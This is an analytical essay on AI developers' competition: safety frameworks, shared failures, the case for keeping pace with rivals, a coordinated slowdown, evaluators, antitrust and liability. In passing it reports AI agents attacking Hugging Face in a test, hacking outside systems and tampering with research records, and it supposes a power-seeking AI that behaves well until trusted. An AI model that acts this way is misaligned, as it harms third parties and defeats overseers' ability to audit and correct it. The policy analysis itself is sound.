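Anthropic was not the first large developer to make some of its protections depend on others. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That was a year before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. (Google DeepMind has revised its framework since.)

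Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, instead reserves its highest risk rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes and whose risk Meta cannot reduce. Read strictly, "uniquely" might exclude a model once a rival's model can do the same, which would make the rating depend on marginal risk.

| Framework | If a rival is less careful | Failures across several companies |
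|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Keeps a limited set of promises; stronger protections depend on a clear lead or careful rivals | Considers the industry's total risk, but has no category for simultaneous failures |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | May adjust its requirements under four conditions | Considers the effect of an adjustment on overall risk, but has no category for simultaneous failures |
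| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) | May not adopt some protections unless others do | Treats safety as a matter for the whole industry, but sets thresholds for its own models |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Gives its highest rating only to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Lists catastrophes that someone could cause with Meta's models |

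The four frameworks cover careless rivals in far more detail than shared failures. All of the developers knew they had rivals, and three of them wrote down how a rival's carelessness might change their own behaviour. But they mostly treated rivals as a reason to be less strict. None of the frameworks requires a developer to consider what would happen if its model and its rivals' models failed on the same day.

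### Were shared failures foreseen?

Researchers had anticipated systemic failures. By 2013 they had described a race that erodes safety, and by 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown how firms that share an algorithm can make the same mistakes. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warned about dependence on a few models.

The companies also foresaw part of the problem. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of AI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause would be "enormous", Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The companies described the competition accurately but still gave way to it in their policies.

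The narrower claim, that the companies' frameworks had no proper plan for shared failures, is much stronger. Such a plan would at least cover what a company does when it finds a flaw its rivals probably share, whom it warns, and how customers can keep working if several models have to go offline together. The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, such as help make a weapon. A model could stay below every threshold and still be part of a shared failure, because the danger comes from how many hospitals and banks rely on it and similar models.

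The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", or dangers that nobody had yet identified, which might have covered such a failure. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI removed this category and now relies on revising the framework once a new danger becomes known. That may work for a danger that grows slowly, but it works badly for a failure that affects everyone on the first day.

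One of Anthropic's better promises could make companies' failures more alike. It has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and costs no more. Amodei calls the wider effort to spread good practices by example a "Race to the Top". Suppose five companies have independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, and all five switch to the same safeguard, which misses 4%. Each company would stop more attacks, but the share of attacks that could get past all five would rise from 0.001% to 4%.

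| An attack gets past | Five independent safeguards | One safeguard that all five use |
|---|---|---|
| A given company's safeguard | 10% | 4% |
| At least one of the five | 41% | 4% |
| All five | 0.001% | 4% |

Copying good safeguards from other companies greatly improves protection against a criminal who needs only one weakly protected model. It helps much less when a hospital hopes to switch to another company's model after its own fails, because both may fail in the same way. Companies should probably still copy good safeguards, since misuse is the more familiar danger, but they also need some defences that differ.

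European rules do only a little more to fill the gap. The AI Act's preamble mentions the risk that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity, so lawmakers had something like a systemic failure in mind. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society. But each company has these duties only for its own models, so it could consider a chain reaction that its model might start without testing whether a competitor's model has the same fault.

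The code has nevertheless led companies to write plans in addition to their voluntary ones, so a developer's best-known framework is not always its whole plan. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Act, and the company says this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices.

The companies also have a reasonable defence, which is that an AI company cannot examine its rivals' unreleased models, and the rivals would have good commercial reasons to refuse if it asked. Similarly, a bank is not expected to test whether the entire financial system could survive a crash, because it cannot see other banks' accounts, so supervisors run those tests. Anthropic writes that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best judges of whether those developers' systems are safe.

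An outside evaluator could start testing for shared failures without a new law. METR has examined confidential material at Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed, it could try the same attacks and faulty tasks on their unreleased models and publish how often both models failed the same test, without revealing how either one works.

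## Is keeping up with rivals sometimes the safer choice?

A company that keeps pace with its rivals may make the world safer if those rivals are careless and it can influence them. Some people at Anthropic use this argument to defend building frontier models, even though they consider AI extremely dangerous. Critics who share their fears reply that each company that moves fast gives the others a reason to hurry.

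### If the careful company drops back

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, argued in a July 2025 interview that AI developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He thinks too many of them don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic slowed down, he expects these developers would welcome the better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise saw little sense in the company making promises on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

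Karnofsky also thinks that a company at the frontier, unlike outsiders, can publish what it learns from watching powerful models in use and can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. He compares this to campaigns for farm animals, which persuaded companies to promise cage-free eggs because the change cost them little. He is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledges that he is not a neutral judge.

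Part of his case now looks weaker. He said in 2025 that it would greatly surprise him if Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wished to slow down. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk and Altman both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Agreeing in public did not commit them to slowing down, however, and not everyone agreed. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, advised that week, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

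A deeper problem is that every company can believe it is the careful one. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, gives a rule for two developers who each divide their resources between safety and speed. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of value lost if the rival wins instead).

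Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance that its AI will be safe, and it values a rival's safe AI at 80% of its own. By testing less, it could raise its chance of winning by a tenth, to 55%, but its chance of being safe would fall by a twentieth, to 85.5%. The proportional fall in safety is half the proportional gain in its chance of winning, so the developer should hurry only if a rival's win would lose it more than about half the value it expects from winning itself. If the rival's AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the developer would lose 47% of that value, so it should keep testing. If the rival's AI has only a 30% chance, the developer would lose 73%, so it should hurry.

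The decision therefore depends on how careless the developer thinks its rival is. If each developer thinks the other is reckless, both will cut their testing, even though both may be wrong about their rival.

Karnofsky's argument is also stronger against quitting than against a short delay. A company that holds back a model for six weeks still has its researchers and its influence over policy.

Karnofsky's forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) predicts that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its rivals, though some critics hope it would at least alarm the public. He describes a long period in which a company can neither show that the danger is low nor convince others that it is high. For example, Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough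 case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could become the right choice. He also points out that the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw. Karpf considered Anthropic the leader by September 2026, so it was in a much better position to offer one than a struggling company would have been.

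### The race to the top

Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and market-like pressure then leads others to adopt them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main evidence comes from asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they made that choice. He writes that once a few recruits have named a particular practice, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

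This is plausible, because companies that compete for scarce researchers have reason to care what those researchers want. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants them to praise. Rivals would then get a false impression of what attracts staff.

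Some of Anthropic's practices have spread, including its published safety framework. Karnofsky also says that training methods meant to stop AI from taking unintended actions are now popular across the industry. As he acknowledges, some people see these methods as ways to make AI more commercially useful, so rivals might have adopted them anyway.

Practices that cost money and attract no customers would be a better test. If rivals adopted such practices soon after losing recruits over them, Amodei would have strong evidence. It would count against him if rivals copied only what was cheap, adopted practices that Anthropic had not tried first just as quickly, or copied Anthropic's retreats as readily as its improvements.

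One promising case is Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which exposes the company to criticism. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals follow, though, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic or the government influenced them.

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards higher safety standards and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second.

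The two men agree that a company can raise standards without leading, although Amodei thinks the effect is weaker. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for staying close to the leader than for leading. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Rivals that don't want to be last have to match that speed, regardless of what they learn from Anthropic about safety.

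### Finding faults while they are small

Some faults appear only when many people use a model. If a fault causes harm once in a million uses, a company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of finding it. Ten million uses by customers would almost certainly reveal it. Supporters of gradual deployment want to find such faults while models are still weak, so that the harm is small and developers can fix them before building more powerful models.

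In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to prevent later dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view. It did little economic damage, but it helped convince Amodei that the industry had to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal test, so developers learned this lesson without a public release.

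Gradual deployment works less well against faults that stay hidden. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that an AI system seeking power might do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Millions of harmless uses would then give false reassurance. He also warned that many customers use AI under agreements that delete all records of their conversations, so investigators might never learn that AI had caused a serious accident. He suggested that companies keep records securely for a limited time, or reward customers who agree to share them.

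Developers also need time to study each model before they release the next, so the benefits of gradual deployment are a good reason to take small steps, but not to take them as quickly as rivals do.

### Lives lost to delay

Delaying AI would also do serious harm if Amodei is right that it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

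Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. If the whole world received it six months late, 5 million more people would die. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower this threshold.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should support a six-month delay for safety work even if the work would remove only a small part of that risk. If they put the risk at 0.01%, they should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. Lost growth matters less in this comparison, because a rich future that arrives six months late is still nearly as rich.

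This calculation is for a worldwide delay. If one company waits while its rivals continue, patients will probably get most of the same cures at about the same time. Delayed cures are therefore a much better argument against a joint slowdown than against one company holding back. But one company's delay also reduces the danger less.

### Fear of authoritarian states

Amodei rejects a pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In January 2026, he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His company has given up some business because of this concern. Constantin reports that it turned away firms under Chinese control.

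But an American company can fall behind without China taking the lead. If Anthropic fell behind, OpenAI or Google would probably lead instead. The argument is stronger against a pause by all American developers.

Even then, racing could be the more dangerous choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because it could lead governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make each side fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The winner might also lose control of its own AI. The paper also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush to build it could provoke the competition that supporters of racing fear.

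That last point could become outdated if China's plans change. Even then, Mowshowitz's reply would hold for a time. He argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei himself supports one of those ways, export controls. Axios reports that he also wrote in January that he considers AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. That risk would remain even if an American company won.

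### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, suggests in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a dangerous machine should consider preventing anyone from building it, instead of trying to build a safer one first. In a 2023 essay in Time, she argues that AI differs from an arms race because the winner may be the AI itself, in which case the country or company that rushes ahead also loses.

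The fact that developers behave as if they are in a race doesn't show that speed is in their interests, as Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't find out what is in its own horse by watching other cities pull theirs in.

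In a commercial version of this argument, a company loses little by being careful if buyers avoid unsafe products and followers can copy the leader's discoveries cheaply. A commenter on the post about incentive gradients expects that companies can still capture much of the value without being first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, doubt that markets punish carelessness so reliably. Their *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people. Both remain giant companies. Copying may also become less useful if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei believes it has since the summer of 2026. A follower three months behind would then have much further to catch up.

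Karnofsky compares AI development to racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill every runner. Grace compares it to a crowd crossing thin ice to reach riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross safely by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint first, and less carefully.

The minefield analogy supports keeping up with rivals, because a careful runner who gets ahead can mark the mines and perhaps stop others from stepping on them, but the thin-ice analogy doesn't, because another sprinter only adds to the strain. Which analogy fits better depends on whether a careful leader's research and warnings protect others more than its speed endangers them.

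### Pausing from behind

A company that is clearly losing might make everyone safer by stopping. If the leader sees that its rival has stopped, it can use some of its lead to work on safety. The company that stopped would have lost anyway, and it is now less likely to suffer a disaster.

For example, a leader's AI might have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the laggard races and the leader hurries, but a 10% chance if the laggard pauses and the leader takes six more months. The laggard values the leader's success at 30, its own at 100 and a disaster at 0. If the laggard can't win, its expected value is 24 if it races and 27 if it pauses, so it should pause. But if racing gives it more than about a 5% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 20% whoever wins, its expected value from racing is above 27 and it should continue.

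Pausing makes sense for a laggard only if several conditions hold. The laggard must have almost no chance of catching up, prefer its rival's victory to a disaster, and gain little from second place. The leader must be able to verify the pause, want to use the time for safety, and be confident of winning even if the laggard resumes. If there are several laggards, all of them must pause.

The leading American developers do not meet these conditions, because they are only months apart and second place is worth billions of dollars. A company much further behind might meet them, but its pause would probably do little, since the leader was not hurrying to stay ahead of it.

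### If nobody can build it safely

A careful company has little reason to keep up with rivals if superintelligence would cause a catastrophe no matter who built it first. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would if it were built with anything like modern methods. They consider even Anthropic reckless and argue that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to stop everyone.

Soares applies this to the claim that a company can race more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build the technology under those circumstances. But he thinks a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change those circumstances.

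Amodei replies that developers can make the risk very small through careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about one way this might work. AI systems of roughly human ability might be flawed, but not all of them would necessarily seek power, so fairly simple measures could be enough to get useful work from them. Within months, they might do millions of person-years of work, including research on how to make their successors safe. Karnofsky puts the odds of a good outcome at about even, though he thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should.

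This plan requires a period when AI is capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. If AI improves itself very quickly, that period could be too short. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is hard to test before someone builds a superintelligence, and it doesn't apply to lesser dangers, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, where a company's safeguards can clearly matter.

### The facts that would settle it

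Different estimates of the risk explain only part of the disagreement. In a 2022 survey by Grace, reported in Time, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. People with similar estimates can still disagree about whether a company like Anthropic can reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company looks great if its methods can solve the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't.

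Whether keeping up is safer also depends on how rivals respond. In an invented example with independent risks, a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and each of its four rivals has a 5% chance unless the careful company's choice changes that.

| The careful company | Each rival's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, and rivals carry on as before | 5% | 18.5% |
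| Leaves, and rivals hurry slightly less | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| Stays, but has no influence | 5% | 20.2% |
| Stays, and its example makes rivals safer | 4% | 16.8% |
| Stays, but its speed cancels most of that benefit | 4.8% | 19.5% |

If leaving would not affect rivals, a company that stays has to cut each rival's risk by about a tenth to offset the risk it adds. If pressure from the company also raises each rival's risk from 5% to 6%, its good example has to cut that risk by about a quarter. Every row would be close to 100% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. If all the risks were a hundredth as large, the rows would differ by at most 0.04 percentage points, and the benefits of faster progress might matter more.

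Nobody can observe the same industry with and without Anthropic, so the effect of its leaving will remain a matter of judgement. Its influence on rivals is easier to study. Researchers could list Anthropic's most burdensome safety practices, find out when each rival adopted them, and ask the people who made those decisions whether they were responding to Anthropic's example, a new law or an accident.

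## Can competitors slow down together?

In September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies said within nine hours of one another that AI development should slow down. By early December, outside evaluators were working inside two of the companies, and Anthropic had delayed its next model. But the companies had not agreed on how fast to develop AI, and no law required them to keep to a set pace.

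### From a staff petition to a White House accord

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

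The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the rate that summer (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators at once,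 whatever its rivals did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to give evaluators employee-like access, in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). None of the three men specified a speed or a date in his reply.

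An antitrust suit followed on 18 September, showing that talk of coordination carries a legal risk. The suit doesn't require anyone to change course unless a court rules or the parties settle.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or deploy its models.

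Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the outside auditor and the board committee matter more than the two internal layers. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

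Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, asking Congress for a law built on five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. All frontier developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. Companies would have to observe a waiting period before using a new model to help improve later ones. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance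 across the industry. Because it would cover internal use, a company could not comply just by holding back a product.

| Step | Who has to do what | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody has to do anything | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators | METR's staff were at work |
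| Altman's reply, September | OpenAI has promised the same | OpenAI had agreements with four organisations |
| White House accord, September | Six companies have a moral duty but no legal one | At least two of the six had brought in outside evaluators |
| Five principles, November | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law | Anthropic had begun to follow parts of them voluntarily |

### Has anyone slowed down?

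Anthropic has changed its plans the most. It has moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.

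That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the law. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the six weeks, but far from all, according to the TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

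The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median results from its model.

| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
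| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait has these effects only if it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain.

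Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is measuring Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland is measuring how soon the danger arrives. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose a lot of ground to competitors for a small gain in safety, which gives each company good reason to want a joint slowdown but to wait until the others agree to it.

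The industry as a whole shows little sign of having slowed. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Amodei's announcement. OpenAI did scrap a model in September, but because the model had faults. Anthropic was reportedly working twice as fast in November as a year earlier. Even if it lost six full weeks, it would make about 77% more progress in a year than at its old pace.

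### Agreeing on a limit

To slow down together, companies first need a defined limit. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes three kinds of limit and proposes using all of them in sequence. An input limit restricts research resources, such as computing power. A safety gate halts development until a model meets a safety standard. A speed limit caps the amount of progress in a given time.

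Input limits are the easiest to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. If companies agreed to halve the computing power they use for research, and better methods then doubled what researchers get out of each chip, research would move as fast as before. A company could also relabel some of its research as work for customers, since both run on the same chips.

Lifland still prefers a cap on research computing to a safety gate. He supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models but expects endless disputes over its decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. A gate could also fail to slow anyone down if the tests were easy to pass.

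A speed limit requires a way to measure progress, and Anthropic and METR have struggled to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. A waiting period avoids this problem because it is measured in days. But Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements and claim that none was significant, even though ten improvements of 5% each compound to 63%.

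Leicht warns that politicians who become frightened before anyone has solved these problems will use blunter methods, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

### Checking, and punishing a breach

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They should be able to check a waiting period fairly easily by comparing the day a model finished training with records of which models did research in the following weeks. AI agents would have to be unable to edit those records, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with theirs in July.

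It also matters who learns the result, and when. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint can collapse if a firm finds out too late what its rival is doing. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information from its evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication. A report that comes out months late might be almost as useful to the public, but it would be useless to a competitor deciding whether to keep waiting. Evaluators could instead tell all the companies within days whether each had kept to the limit, and publish the details later.

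Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. A company that wanted to break a promise could presumably end the arrangement first, although its rivals would notice.

Penalties have to be larger when inspectors may miss breaches. In the earlier game between two companies, with a private loss of 100, a penalty above 25 was enough to make a company wait if its rival waited, assuming any breach was certain to be penalized. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 50, and if they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 250.

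The voluntary steps of 2026 rely mostly on embarrassment to deter cheating. The companies could also threaten to speed up again if one of them cheated, but that would punish the public along with the cheat. Amodei, as quoted by Stanton, wants the law to enforce restraint because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger everyone.

### Developers outside the agreement

An American slowdown can last only as long as America's lead, as Amodei acknowledges in a passage Berkowitz quotes. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, their lead lasts a year, and they make six months' progress in that time. If they slow to three-quarters speed, it lasts two years, and they make 18 months' progress. Either way, they gain six months for safety work before the Chinese developers catch up.

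Amodei hopes to have an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of model weights. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

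So far, the two governments have got no further than the hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't require either government to slow down, but it could help in an emergency, and officials who report accidents to each other may find it easier to discuss limits.

A limit on open-weight developers has to apply before they publish a model's weights. Slowing the leaders might also slow these developers a little, since some use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of more capable ones. A developer with enough chips and good researchers of its own would not depend on distillation.

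### Permission to cooperate

Antitrust law prohibits certain agreements between competitors, and a joint slowdown could easily look like one. If car makers agreed to delay their new models, buyers would wait longer and might pay more for the old ones. American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

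Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad, and left that question to Congress. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a slowdown on the grounds that competition makes AI dangerous.

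Antitrust law therefore hinders the mutual promises that would help companies in an assurance game. A company can slow down on its own without breaking the law, but a promise to slow down if a rival does too may invite an illegal agreement. That risk is probably one reason the companies have addressed so many of their proposals to the government. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition.

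An article in Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Anthropic has also asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are allowed. Such guidance would make it easier for companies to share test results or warn one another about a flaw, but it would not bind the courts, and private parties could still sue.

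The Lawfare article also proposes legislation to create safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they follow set conditions. Congress could extend this protection to agreements on pace, perhaps for a limited time and with a regulator at every meeting to stop the companies from fixing prices. Congress could instead limit the pace by law. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with one another.

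### Making haste less profitable

Governments can also slow the race by changing what each company gains or loses, without asking the companies to trust one another.

Amodei wants to keep the existing rules on liability alongside any new law. AI companies that failed to take reasonable care would pay for the resulting harm in proportion to their fault, even if they had complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on this and agrees, and neither thinks liability is enough without regulation.

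One weakness is the standard of reasonable care. If every developer skips the same test, each can argue that skipping it is normal practice. A court could reject this argument, but it is strongest when many systems fail together. Strict liability would remove this defense because a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. However, the company could still go bankrupt before paying the victims.

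Mandatory insurance makes a company pay for risk in advance, through its premium. If insurers charged careless developers more, developers would have a reason to take care. For the largest disasters, however, the premium would be too small to deter a company from deploying early. In the earlier example, a company expects $25 billion more from deploying early than from waiting, if its rival waits, and early deployment carries a 5% risk of disaster. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover for harm to the public. A fair premium for that much cover would be $1 billion. To make the company wait, the premium would have to exceed $25 billion, which would require more than $500 billion of cover. Insurance could do much more to prevent smaller accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate the odds.

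Licensing and release rules act more directly. If no company may deploy a model until it passes a test, none can profit by deploying an untested one or has to fear that a rival will. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei supported tests before release and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal would write recent state laws into federal law and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body.

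The two companies disagree about whether states should be able to make their own rules once a federal law is in place. OpenAI's proposal would stop them from doing so in this area. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. A dispute like this could delay a bill that both companies otherwise support.

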